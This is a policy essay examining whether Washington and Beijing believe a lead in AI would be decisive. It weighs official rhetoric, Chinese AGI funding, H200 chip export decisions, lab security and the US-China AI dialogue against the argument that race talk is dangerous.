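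Trump's remarks in September 2026 about one winner, one loser and no second place are the strongest of these statements. They came at an event where he was promoting American companies, and he gave no reason why the loser would stay beaten. A president's words matter more than an adviser's post, but Sacks explained his view, so his post is better evidence of the reasoning inside the White House in 2025.

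### Chinese military writing

Chinese military writers come closer than the State Council to calling an AI lead decisive. They divide modern warfare into three stages: mechanised, with tanks and aircraft; "informationised", with networks and sensors; and "intelligentised", with AI. The Chinese government adopted this scheme in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, which says "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

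Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, reported a more dramatic version in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, so that an army that waited for people to make every decision would lose to one that didn't. Neither this prediction nor the US Commission's warning about an "invitation to disaster" covers what happens when both armies have AI.

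Other Chinese authors are less confident that their side is ready. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worrying about data, networks and whether AI systems can be trusted. These articles give their authors' opinions, and officers may have reasons to exaggerate a technology's promise or the problems that need funding. The white paper has more authority but is much vaguer.

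In its summary of Chinese strategy, NSCAI attributed to Beijing the view that AI will "fundamentally reshape military and economic competition in the coming decades". This is a big claim about AI's importance, but it doesn't amount to claim 3 because a change that takes decades gives the other side plenty of time to respond.

### Is the Chinese state trying to build AGI?

Researchers disagree about whether the Chinese government has adopted the goal of reaching AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, argues that China and the United States are racing to AGI and that the Chinese government shares this goal with companies such as DeepSeek. Other researchers think Chinese policy is mainly about putting AI to use.

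The CSET evidence is mostly about institutions. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". In November 2022 researchers from Peking University helped set up an institute in the same zone. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, used to teach at the University of California, Los Angeles, and also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Hannas and colleagues describe the groups behind these two projects as China's largest state-funded AGI research blocs.

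The best evidence is a guide for AGI research that the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main research funding body, released in January 2025. In one section, the foundation asks for realistic simulations in which many AI agents interact. A funding guide is better evidence than a speech because scientists can apply for money under it.

The earlier CSET study also covers companies and laboratories, and describes work at about 30 organisations. One of them, a national laboratory under the internet company Baidu, announced plans in 2017 for a "general AI" research platform. In 2021 the research arm of the e-commerce company Alibaba described a new model as a step towards the world's leading AGI model.

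The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can refer to less capable AI than "AGI" does in English. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term refers to more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level. They preferred to translate it as "general AI", and said it was unproductive to ask who would reach AGI first. Three years later, three of the same researchers treated the race as confirmed and defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. China's programmes may well have become more ambitious in those years, and DeepSeek made them look more credible. But an institute with 通用人工智能 in its name isn't necessarily trying to build AI that surpasses human intelligence.

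The small scale of the Wuhan programme is another reason for caution. The computing centre that hosts its main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure counts the low-precision operations normally used to train AI, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about the same time, Elon Musk's company xAI was starting up a single American data centre with around 100,000 H100s. All the computing centres in Wuhan together were expected to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025, which on the same assumption is less than a third of the xAI site's capacity.

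Hannas and colleagues could reply that the Wuhan researchers are deliberately trying something different. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks", and he wants AI to learn by acting in a real or simulated environment, as animals do, instead of from huge amounts of text. If he is right, he may need far fewer chips. Nobody has yet shown that either this approach or the American one leads to AGI.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote the introduction to the English translation of Di's essay. She writes that the pursuit of superintelligence has become the dominant approach in the United States, while the Chinese leadership "so far seems to favour" using AI for specific purposes. Di describes Chinese companies that sell AI for mines, ports, hospitals and workshops and look for paying customers from the start. One firm he visited automates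 laboratory experiments for drug and chip makers.

Di accepts that DeepSeek and some other companies are pursuing general-purpose AI. He thinks that by giving models away, they keep American companies from gaining a monopoly and bring other countries onto China's side. He compares this to Mao's civil war strategy of winning the countryside before the cities, and wants China to capture foreign markets early, even at a loss. He wants China to win, but he expects the outcome to depend on data, talented people and cheap products, as it would in a long commercial rivalry.

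Di's account is weak evidence about the state, because he isn't an official and his claim that Chinese people are too practical to believe in a godlike machine is a stereotype. The policy texts are better evidence for his view. The State Council's AI Plus targets are for the use of AI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in calling for China to explore pathways to it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because in Wuhan AI applications are supposed to lead to AGI. Local companies and public services are to use AI, and the AI is to learn from them. According to Hannas and colleagues, the computing centre was already serving about 300 companies by September 2024. Chinese officials' interest in applications therefore does not prove that they have given up on AGI, and a programme with AGI in its title may work mostly on applications for factories.

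CSET has established well that the Chinese state funds research it calls AGI research. It is much less clear that senior leaders expect AGI soon or have built national policy around getting it first. The Wuhan researchers also describe mostly domestic uses. Zhu has said that his "social simulator" could help manage very large cities, for example by monitoring the movement of people. A government could want that even if it didn't expect AGI to give it power over the United States.

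## Whether government conduct fits belief in a decisive lead

A government's decisions about chips, money and secrecy may be better evidence of what it expects from an AI lead than its speeches and research guides, because those decisions can cost it billions of dollars or end a useful relationship.

If a government were convinced that whoever got far enough ahead in AI would prevail whatever its rival then did, it should deny the rival advanced chips almost regardless of the consequences. It should guard AI laboratories like weapons sites, because one theft could give the rival the same system. It should fund or direct the leading projects rather than leave them to investors who might lose patience, and it should refuse any limit that might let the rival catch up. A government that considers AI an important industry will do some of this too, but it will weigh each measure against lost sales,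 annoyed allies and slower research.

The prediction about limits holds only for a government that expects to win, because one that expects to lose a decisive race should want limits that also bind its rival. China's best models trail those of the US, so China's willingness to discuss controls on AI is weak evidence of whether its leaders think a lead would be decisive.

### American chips for Chinese customers

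US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times since 2025, and so has Chinese policy on buying them.

| Date | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, which in effect stops sales | – |
| May 2025 | Withdraws Biden's worldwide chip rule | – |
| July and August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | Discourages companies from buying it |
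| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows the much faster H200, case by case | Restricts imports |
| August 2026 | – | Admits some H200s, case by case |
| November 2026 | Bars advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers | Threatens countermeasures |

The withdrawal of the worldwide rule is the least informative of these decisions. The rule mostly limited sales to third countries, and earlier controls already covered China. Someone who thought an AI lead decisive might still have wanted to keep the rule, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in those countries. The Commerce Department did not end that access for another eighteen months.

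The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within the 2023 limits, is better evidence. When the administration allowed sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. He was applying the Action Plan's argument about ecosystems to the main rival. The 15% fee also suggests an ordinary commercial bargain, since no share of the revenue would justify the sales if the chips might decide the contest.

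After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip that computes more than six times as fast as the H20. The conditions in the January rule include independent testing, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

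By May 2026 Washington had cleared 272,000 AI chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to House committee records reported by Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts approvals for all buyers at nearly 880,000. The data centre that xAI started up in 2024 had around 100,000 H100s, an older chip that is about as fast as the H200 but has less memory. If most of the approved chips were H200s, they would be enough for almost nine such sites.

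Allowing H200 sales to China is hard to reconcile with a policy of denying it chips almost regardless of the consequences. Officials did limit the quantity, approving 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba requested. The H200 is also two generations behind Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. By allowing it and barring newer chips, Trump more or less returned to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022, under which China gets better chips as American ones improve. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But he added that China would then make its own.

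On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The main obstacle to these exports was in Beijing. The Commerce Department had been approving them for months, and three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to work faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

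### The chips in Hong Kong

Chinese officials have let in H200s only in small batches. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

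The figure of 600,000 chips is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter that ended in October, and much less for the quarter before. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

Chinese developers would lose a lot of computing power by going without even a third of that number. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders", but Alibaba's request for 950,000 chips suggests demand was not the problem. If Chinese leaders thought the next two or three years would settle the contest, they should have let the chips in. Keeping the chips out makes sense if those leaders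 expect a long competition, in which a Chinese chip industry will be worth more than a year or two of faster training.

But Beijing gave up less computing power than these numbers imply, because Chinese companies could use American chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to end that access. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not say why.

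The November rule is the closest Trump's administration has come to denying chips almost regardless of the economic loss, but that loss may be small. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. The timing also suggests that something other than a new view of AI prompted the rule. Jensen Huang had left as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and members of Congress were asking why officials had approved so many sales.

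### Who pays, and who guards the laboratories

The US government funds very little of frontier AI development, unlike the Manhattan Project, which it paid for. Budget requests for non-defence AI research were around $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s, and the Pentagon asked for another $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. Together these requests equal about 6% of the $285.9 billion in private American AI investment that Stanford counted. In 2025 the government bought roughly a tenth of Intel, a struggling chipmaker, but it left the funding of frontier model developers to private investors.

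The lack of added public money is weaker evidence against belief in a decisive lead than it looks. A president who expected such a lead might see no reason to add any when investors are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. But he should still want control over what the companies do with the AI they build, and Trump left them to police themselves in the White House accord of September 2026.

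Chinese state funding seems aimed more at independence than at reaching AGI first. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan in capital, and a national AI fund that followed in early 2025 has about 60 billion. Beijing also has not pooled the country's scarce chips in one project. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others each train their own models, which is good for a competitive industry but would be an odd approach if only the first to reach AGI could win.

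Wartime Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bombs, had fences, military guards and censors who read the mail. The Action Plan asks agencies only to work with AI developers to guard against hackers and insiders, and the September accord covers what models might do but not their theft. In Shenzhen, Trump made light of the spying allegation in the Huang case. A president would be unlikely to make light of spying at a weapons laboratory, although Trump was there for a summit with Xi and had reason to keep it friendly.

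China comes closer to the weapons-site model in how it treats AI workers. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports. Since 2020, companies have also needed a licence to export certain AI techniques, such as recommendation algorithms. Yet the government encourages Chinese companies to publish some of their best models for anyone to download. If those models held a decisive secret, publishing them would defeat the purpose of restricting the engineers.

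The two policies fit together better if Beijing is protecting know-how. A published model doesn't reveal how its developers prepared the data or which approaches failed, but a rival who hired the engineers would learn both. Governments protect ordinary industries this way too. South Korea restricts the transfer of important chip technology abroad and prosecutes engineers who take it to Chinese competitors, even though few people there think memory chips will decide which country dominates the world.

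### Brakes, guardrails and the dialogue with China

Trump said in late September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). We would expect this from a leader who thinks a lost lead can't be regained, but also from one who dislikes regulation. Trump had been cutting rules for oil, gas and finance long before he took an interest in AI.

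The same week, he and Xi announced a dialogue on AI. They had agreed to one in principle in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of trade talks, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

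The two governments use different names for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and claims that Xi agreed to the new term. Chinese officials kept the old term. The state news agency's English report, in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), uses "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", and the Chinese press writes 中美人工智能对话 ("China-US AI dialogue"). Both names refer to the same subject, since "Super Intelligence" is now just Washington's name for AI.

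According to the fact sheet, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the two countries will also set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November, and United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the date as 27 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent expected it to cover shared testing methods and direct warnings of serious incidents. By the end of the month, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place or any result from it. Nor had they explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, a gap that *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) had pointed out ten days before the scheduled date.

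Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump promised "joint guardrails", without giving details, and Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must take part in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements from the talks mention this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi had proposed that the two countries keep AI "under human control". This wording is broader and vaguer than Bessent's. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that people and not AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

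None of this limits how capable a model either country may build, so a government that expected a decisive lead could agree to all of it. Bessent made nearly this point when he said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. A strict rule on human involvement would be a real concession if armies gain their advantage by acting faster than people can follow. But "no major military operation" without a person involved may only mean that somebody has to give the order, as now.

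Trump's own view was also unclear. At the press conference where he promised guardrails, he said "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), but he also repeated that he was willing to sell China older chips.

### Lobbying, divided agencies and trade

A serious objection to judging a government's beliefs by its conduct is that governments are not single people. The H200 record could have come about even if many senior US officials thought an AI lead would be decisive.

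Huang had lobbied hard for the sales. Lutnick favoured them, while Bessent was more hawkish towards China. Some of the licensing office's decisions are also hard to explain by any theory of AI. It approved a buyer called New Matrix whose listed address was an empty building, according to a New York Times investigation described in Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. A competent licensing office would presumably have inspected the site whether or not it considered each chip vital.

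Trade matters at least as much. Fudan University scholars observed in May that trade negotiators had begun coordinating the AI talks, and expected more focus on trade questions such as export controls. China can restrict the rare earths and other minerals that American factories need, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A president might allow H200 sales to China to secure those minerals, even if he thought chips were extremely important.

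In 1946 Britain's Labour government sold Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union, even though ministers knew that jet engines mattered in war. The government was short of money and hoped for better relations. Soviet engineers copied the engines for the MiG-15 fighter, which was shooting down Western aircraft over Korea within five years.

The number of chips sold does not show what Trump, Bessent or Kessler privately believes, but it is better evidence about the government as a whole. The more widely and strongly officials believe that a lead in AI is decisive, the less a company's sales or a supply of minerals should sway them. Officials were more receptive to Nvidia's lobbying than they would have been to a request to sell nuclear warheads. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that a strong, widely shared belief in a decisive lead has not governed US chip policy since 2025.

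The same caution applies to conduct that seems to reflect belief in a decisive lead, because it may have other motives. A scandal helps explain the November rule, and Huawei benefits when Beijing keeps Nvidia out of China.

Selling chips might also be the best way to stay ahead. If H200s reduce demand for Huawei's chips, Huawei has less money to improve them, and the American lead lasts longer. An official who expected the decisive moment in 2036 could also consistently support selling H200s in 2026, since those chips would be obsolete by then. Chip sales are therefore evidence mainly about whether officials expect a decisive moment in the next few years.

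### Decisions that would tell us more

The most useful evidence would be choices that a government would make only if it believed in a decisive lead, or only if it did not, and that companies and trade negotiators have no reason to push for.

| Decision | If the government does it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Washington requires weapons-grade security at AI companies, even if this slows them by months | Strong evidence of belief | Some evidence against |
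| Beijing bans the release of China's best models | Strong evidence of belief | Some evidence against |
| Washington sells China its newest chips | Strong evidence against belief | Little evidence |
| Beijing lets in the H200s held in Hong Kong | Some evidence that it thinks the next few years are critical | Good evidence that it expects a long contest |
| Washington accepts a verified limit on training larger models | Strong evidence against belief | Little evidence |

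Security requirements for AI developers are probably the best test of whether the US government believes in a decisive lead. Developers would resist clearances, isolated networks and limits on foreign staff, and the government could not trade these measures for concessions from other countries. It would impose them only if it wanted the security itself. Milder requirements would be much weaker evidence, because companies guard valuable software anyway.

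Accepting a limit on training is a good test of whether US leaders believe in a decisive lead only if the United States is ahead when it accepts. Leaders who expected to win a decisive race would have little reason to accept a limit unless they feared losing control of the technology more than they valued winning. Trump came close to expressing that fear in November, when he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super".

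China's handling of the H200 chips in Hong Kong is now a better test than it was in the summer of whether its government believes a lead in AI would be decisive. When Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad, officials could turn the H200s away with little harm to Chinese developers. If the new US rule stops those rentals, turning the H200s away will hurt developers much more.

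## Why governments use this language and what it does

The White House has promised dominance since 2025 while approving sales of advanced chips to China, so belief in a decisive lead can't be the whole reason for the word. Officials may also want money or attention inside their own government, or they may be sending a message abroad. Companies that profit from a race may have encouraged the language. All of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts strong language in different places and at different times.

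### What officials believe

Officials who sincerely think the first country to reach AGI will prevail should talk that way in private too. There is some evidence that Biden's advisers did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with them came back to China, whatever they said in public. The advisers had apparently weighed every move by whether it would stop China from getting ahead in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

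A background conversation isn't really private, because officials know reporters will use it. These officials were also about to leave office and had a record to defend. But they seem to have gone further on background than Biden did in his 2024 memorandum, which suggests that the public wording understated what some of them believed.

The Trump administration used the stronger language of the two, but some of its prominent officials rejected the main argument for a decisive lead. Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said that talk of AGI arriving soon was harmful and had turned out to be mistaken, according to Transformer, and David Sacks had rejected a rapid take-off. Judging belief by wording alone would therefore rank the two administrations in the wrong order.

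### Money and attention

If officials use strong language to win budgets, it should appear close to requests for money, as it does in the Commission chairs' letter. Schmidt and Work wrote that they took "seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States" as AI leader within a decade, and a few paragraphs later they asked for tens of billions of dollars for chips and research. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

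The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI improved so much in those years that the Pentagon would probably have asked for more anyway, so the increase doesn't show how much the talk of China contributed. Bureaucratic ambition may have shaped Chinese texts as well. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster suspected that the science ministry had used the 2017 plan to restore its importance.

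The search for money explains Trump's January 2025 order less well, since he mainly told agencies to remove rules. But officials also compete for attention, and one who presents an AI education programme as a contribution to American dominance connects it with something the President cares about. Trump had also been using "dominance" for energy since 2017, so habit may explain some of the word's appeal.

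### Companies that gain from a race

By 2018, American technology companies were using the threat of China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that year that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The Intercept (2019) reported similar warnings from technology and defence companies. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, wanted an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race.

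Companies and investors have since used the argument in debates over many different policies. In its comments to the White House on the future Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website that said a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds the same argument in debates over competition law, data privacy and industrial subsidies. It argues that an occasional talking point has become an established position shared by companies, the military and parts of government.

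Companies can also get their language into official texts. Michael Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan's introduction, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

This shows that companies use the language and have access to officials, but not that officials would have spoken differently without them. One episode suggests that officials can resist a sales pitch. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public funding so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the claim was just a way to sell OpenAI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) also gives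 officials a larger role. It reviews academic and policy writing on the idea of an AI cold war and finds that the idea came largely from government figures and policy commentators who treated AI as a matter of national security.

The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the White House's move towards exports partly to the interests of technology companies that had earned as much as they could under the controls. If so, lobbying had more effect on what officials meant by winning than on whether they talked about it.

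Transformer has its own interests in this debate. The article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of race language. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported two of the research organisations it says influenced Biden's policy.

### Signals to rivals and allies

If the words are signals, we would expect officials to adjust them to the audience and the diplomatic calendar. China clearly does this when it writes to foreign governments about equality and to its own officials about strategic initiative. The Action Plan also has a foreign audience, since it invites other countries to join an American AI alliance. A government choosing a supplier may prefer the one that looks likely to win.

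Marina Zhang (2026), in an article published by the University of Technology Sydney, described Washington and Beijing as "laying down markers" before their leaders met in May. One of her examples was a US decision to tighten compliance rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong. Such decisions are more credible signals than claims of dominance because they impose costs, which a claim alone does not. Trump's milder language of September 2026 came within days of his agreement with Xi on an AI dialogue, so it may have been a signal. But it also fits the Hindustan Times's explanation that he was trying to make AI more popular with Americans.

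### How each side cites the other

Since 2017, each government has used the other's plans to justify its own. In its plan that year, China's State Council pointed to strategies issued by the major developed countries, without naming any. The obvious candidate is the AI research plan the Obama White House published in October 2016.

American readers then took China's plan as a reason for an American one. In April 2018, an article in Defense One contrasted China's plans to "lead" in AI with the lack of a US strategy. A speaker on the podcast Computer Says Maybe recalls that people treated the Chinese plan as evidence of a long-term strategy for technological domination, partly because few American specialists understood both AI and China.

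The Commission chairs' phrase "within a decade" matches the State Council's date of 2030, then nine years away, but the chairs added their own interpretation when they described the goal as surpassing the United States. The State Department's phrase "dominant position" similarly made the Chinese wording sound more directed at other countries than it was.

Like the Commission chairs, Di Dongsheng, writing from the Chinese side, saw more of a race in the other country's policy than its official plan describes. He cited the Action Plan near the start of his September 2025 essay, then explained American policy as a quest for the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people. Di wrote that Americans fear China will reach AGI first and hope to win the whole strategic competition by getting there before it does. This fairly describes some people in Silicon Valley and the congressional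 commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the Action Plan's argument rests on the size of the American ecosystem.

The title of China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which came out three days after the American one, may show a smaller link. Webster told Hendrix that the timing was probably a coincidence, but that Beijing doesn't always call such proposals "action plans". He wondered whether officials had chosen the name because they expected an American plan.

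Officials and scholars on each side cite the other side's words, but this doesn't establish that those words caused policy, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. The White House had an AI research plan before China published its own. The State Council mainly called for wider use of AI in its AI Plus opinions, and it issued them a month after the Action Plan, too soon for the American wording to have shaped most of them. Officials can also cite a rival to justify what they had already decided to do. Drafts or minutes showing changes made after a rival's document appeared would be much better evidence, but neither government has published any.

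Each government's actions are easier to connect to the other's actions than to the other's language. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which US technology controls lead China to look for leverage, including over Taiwan. That would happen even if both governments described their policies in neutral terms.

### The argument that race talk is dangerous

The best-known warning about this language came a few months after China's plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of merely talking about one. They argued that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambitious goals, and looked for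 other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

Talk of a race could by itself do harm by changing how people see caution. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on the Cambridge paper to argue that people who believe they are in a race see ethical considerations as "impediments". For example, an engineer who wants another month of testing may seem to be helping the other side.

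Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the idea in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). At the time, he saw many separate AI competitions with different and changing leaders. He thought this might change if AGI came to seem imminent, because people might then expect one competitor to gain an unassailable lead, leaving no room for several winners. One slide reads "Beliefs matter". Two governments that both expected one side to gain a decisive lead could end up racing for it even if no such lead were possible.

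By 2025 he was much more critical. In a paper later published as a book chapter, he called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, since a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He argued that almost all promotion of the stronger versions of this story came from the West, often from people who stood to gain, and that the real race to AGI was mostly between American companies. "Fiction" is too strong for the rivalry as a whole, since China funds research it calls AGI research and the two countries' companies compete for the same customers. The word is more defensible for the claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world.

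In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think some promoters of the story believe it and others may be exaggerating the threat, as interest groups with privileged information have done before. They worry most that the story could come true, because China may feel compelled to race if Americans insist that it is already racing. There is little public sign of this so far. China's five-year plan came out eight months after the Action Plan and still gave AGI only a minor place.

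US dominance language may weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the US AI Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way for US language to affect Chinese policy.

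### What researchers have measured

Studies that measure race language are much rarer than essays about it. Daniel Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words about AI by politicians, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Almost all the metaphors he found were of four types: a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war, and building something. He argues that companies choose their metaphors deliberately, unlike advocates of safer AI. His sample shows that contest metaphors are common in the West, but it includes no Chinese texts, and counting metaphors can't show whether they change anyone's mind.

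In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, people rated on a seven-point scale whether AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India. An experiment in the survey varied the features of proposed regulations to see which ones people preferred, but it did not test language about an AI race. Still, years of hearing about a race have evidently not turned most Americans against regulation.

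Researchers could test the effect of this language directly with a simple experiment. They could tell a random half of respondents that America must beat China in AI, tell the other half nothing about China, and then ask everyone whether companies should have to test their models before release. Published experiments of this kind on AI are hard to find.

The closest substitute is a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that careful safety work was often undone when a trailing country started a conflict near the end of the game to stop the leader from locking in its power and values. Players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. The games suggest that it is dangerous for countries to believe a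 decisive lead is possible, but they didn't test the effect of wording, and players may start wars more readily than real leaders because they risk nothing.

### The case for naming the rival

Defenders of competitive language reply that the rivalry is real and that people in a democracy need to hear about it before they will pay for a response. Schmidt and Work made this case in 2021 when they called their findings an "uncomfortable message". American history offers some support. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, fear of a rival led Congress to pass the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science and languages. Congress might otherwise have refused to fund these useful programs.

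But fear can also mobilise the wrong effort. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and American intelligence soon established that the United States was ahead. Whether naming a rival helps depends on how accurately the rival is described, so mistranslations and claims about a Chinese race to AGI matter.

Defenders also argue that softer words would change nothing. US chip policy supports them, because it has not closely followed the wording. Biden sought the largest possible lead while using the milder word "leadership". Trump wrote of dominance but let Nvidia sell China the H200, and his administration tightened the chip rules seven weeks after his language became milder.

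The critics have a better case on regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that America would beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Trump's January 2025 order required officials to review Biden's AI policies by the standard of dominance. Chatham House (2023) had warned that calling AI a race might be acceptable in a strategy but could cause trouble once officials had to put ethical safeguards into practice.
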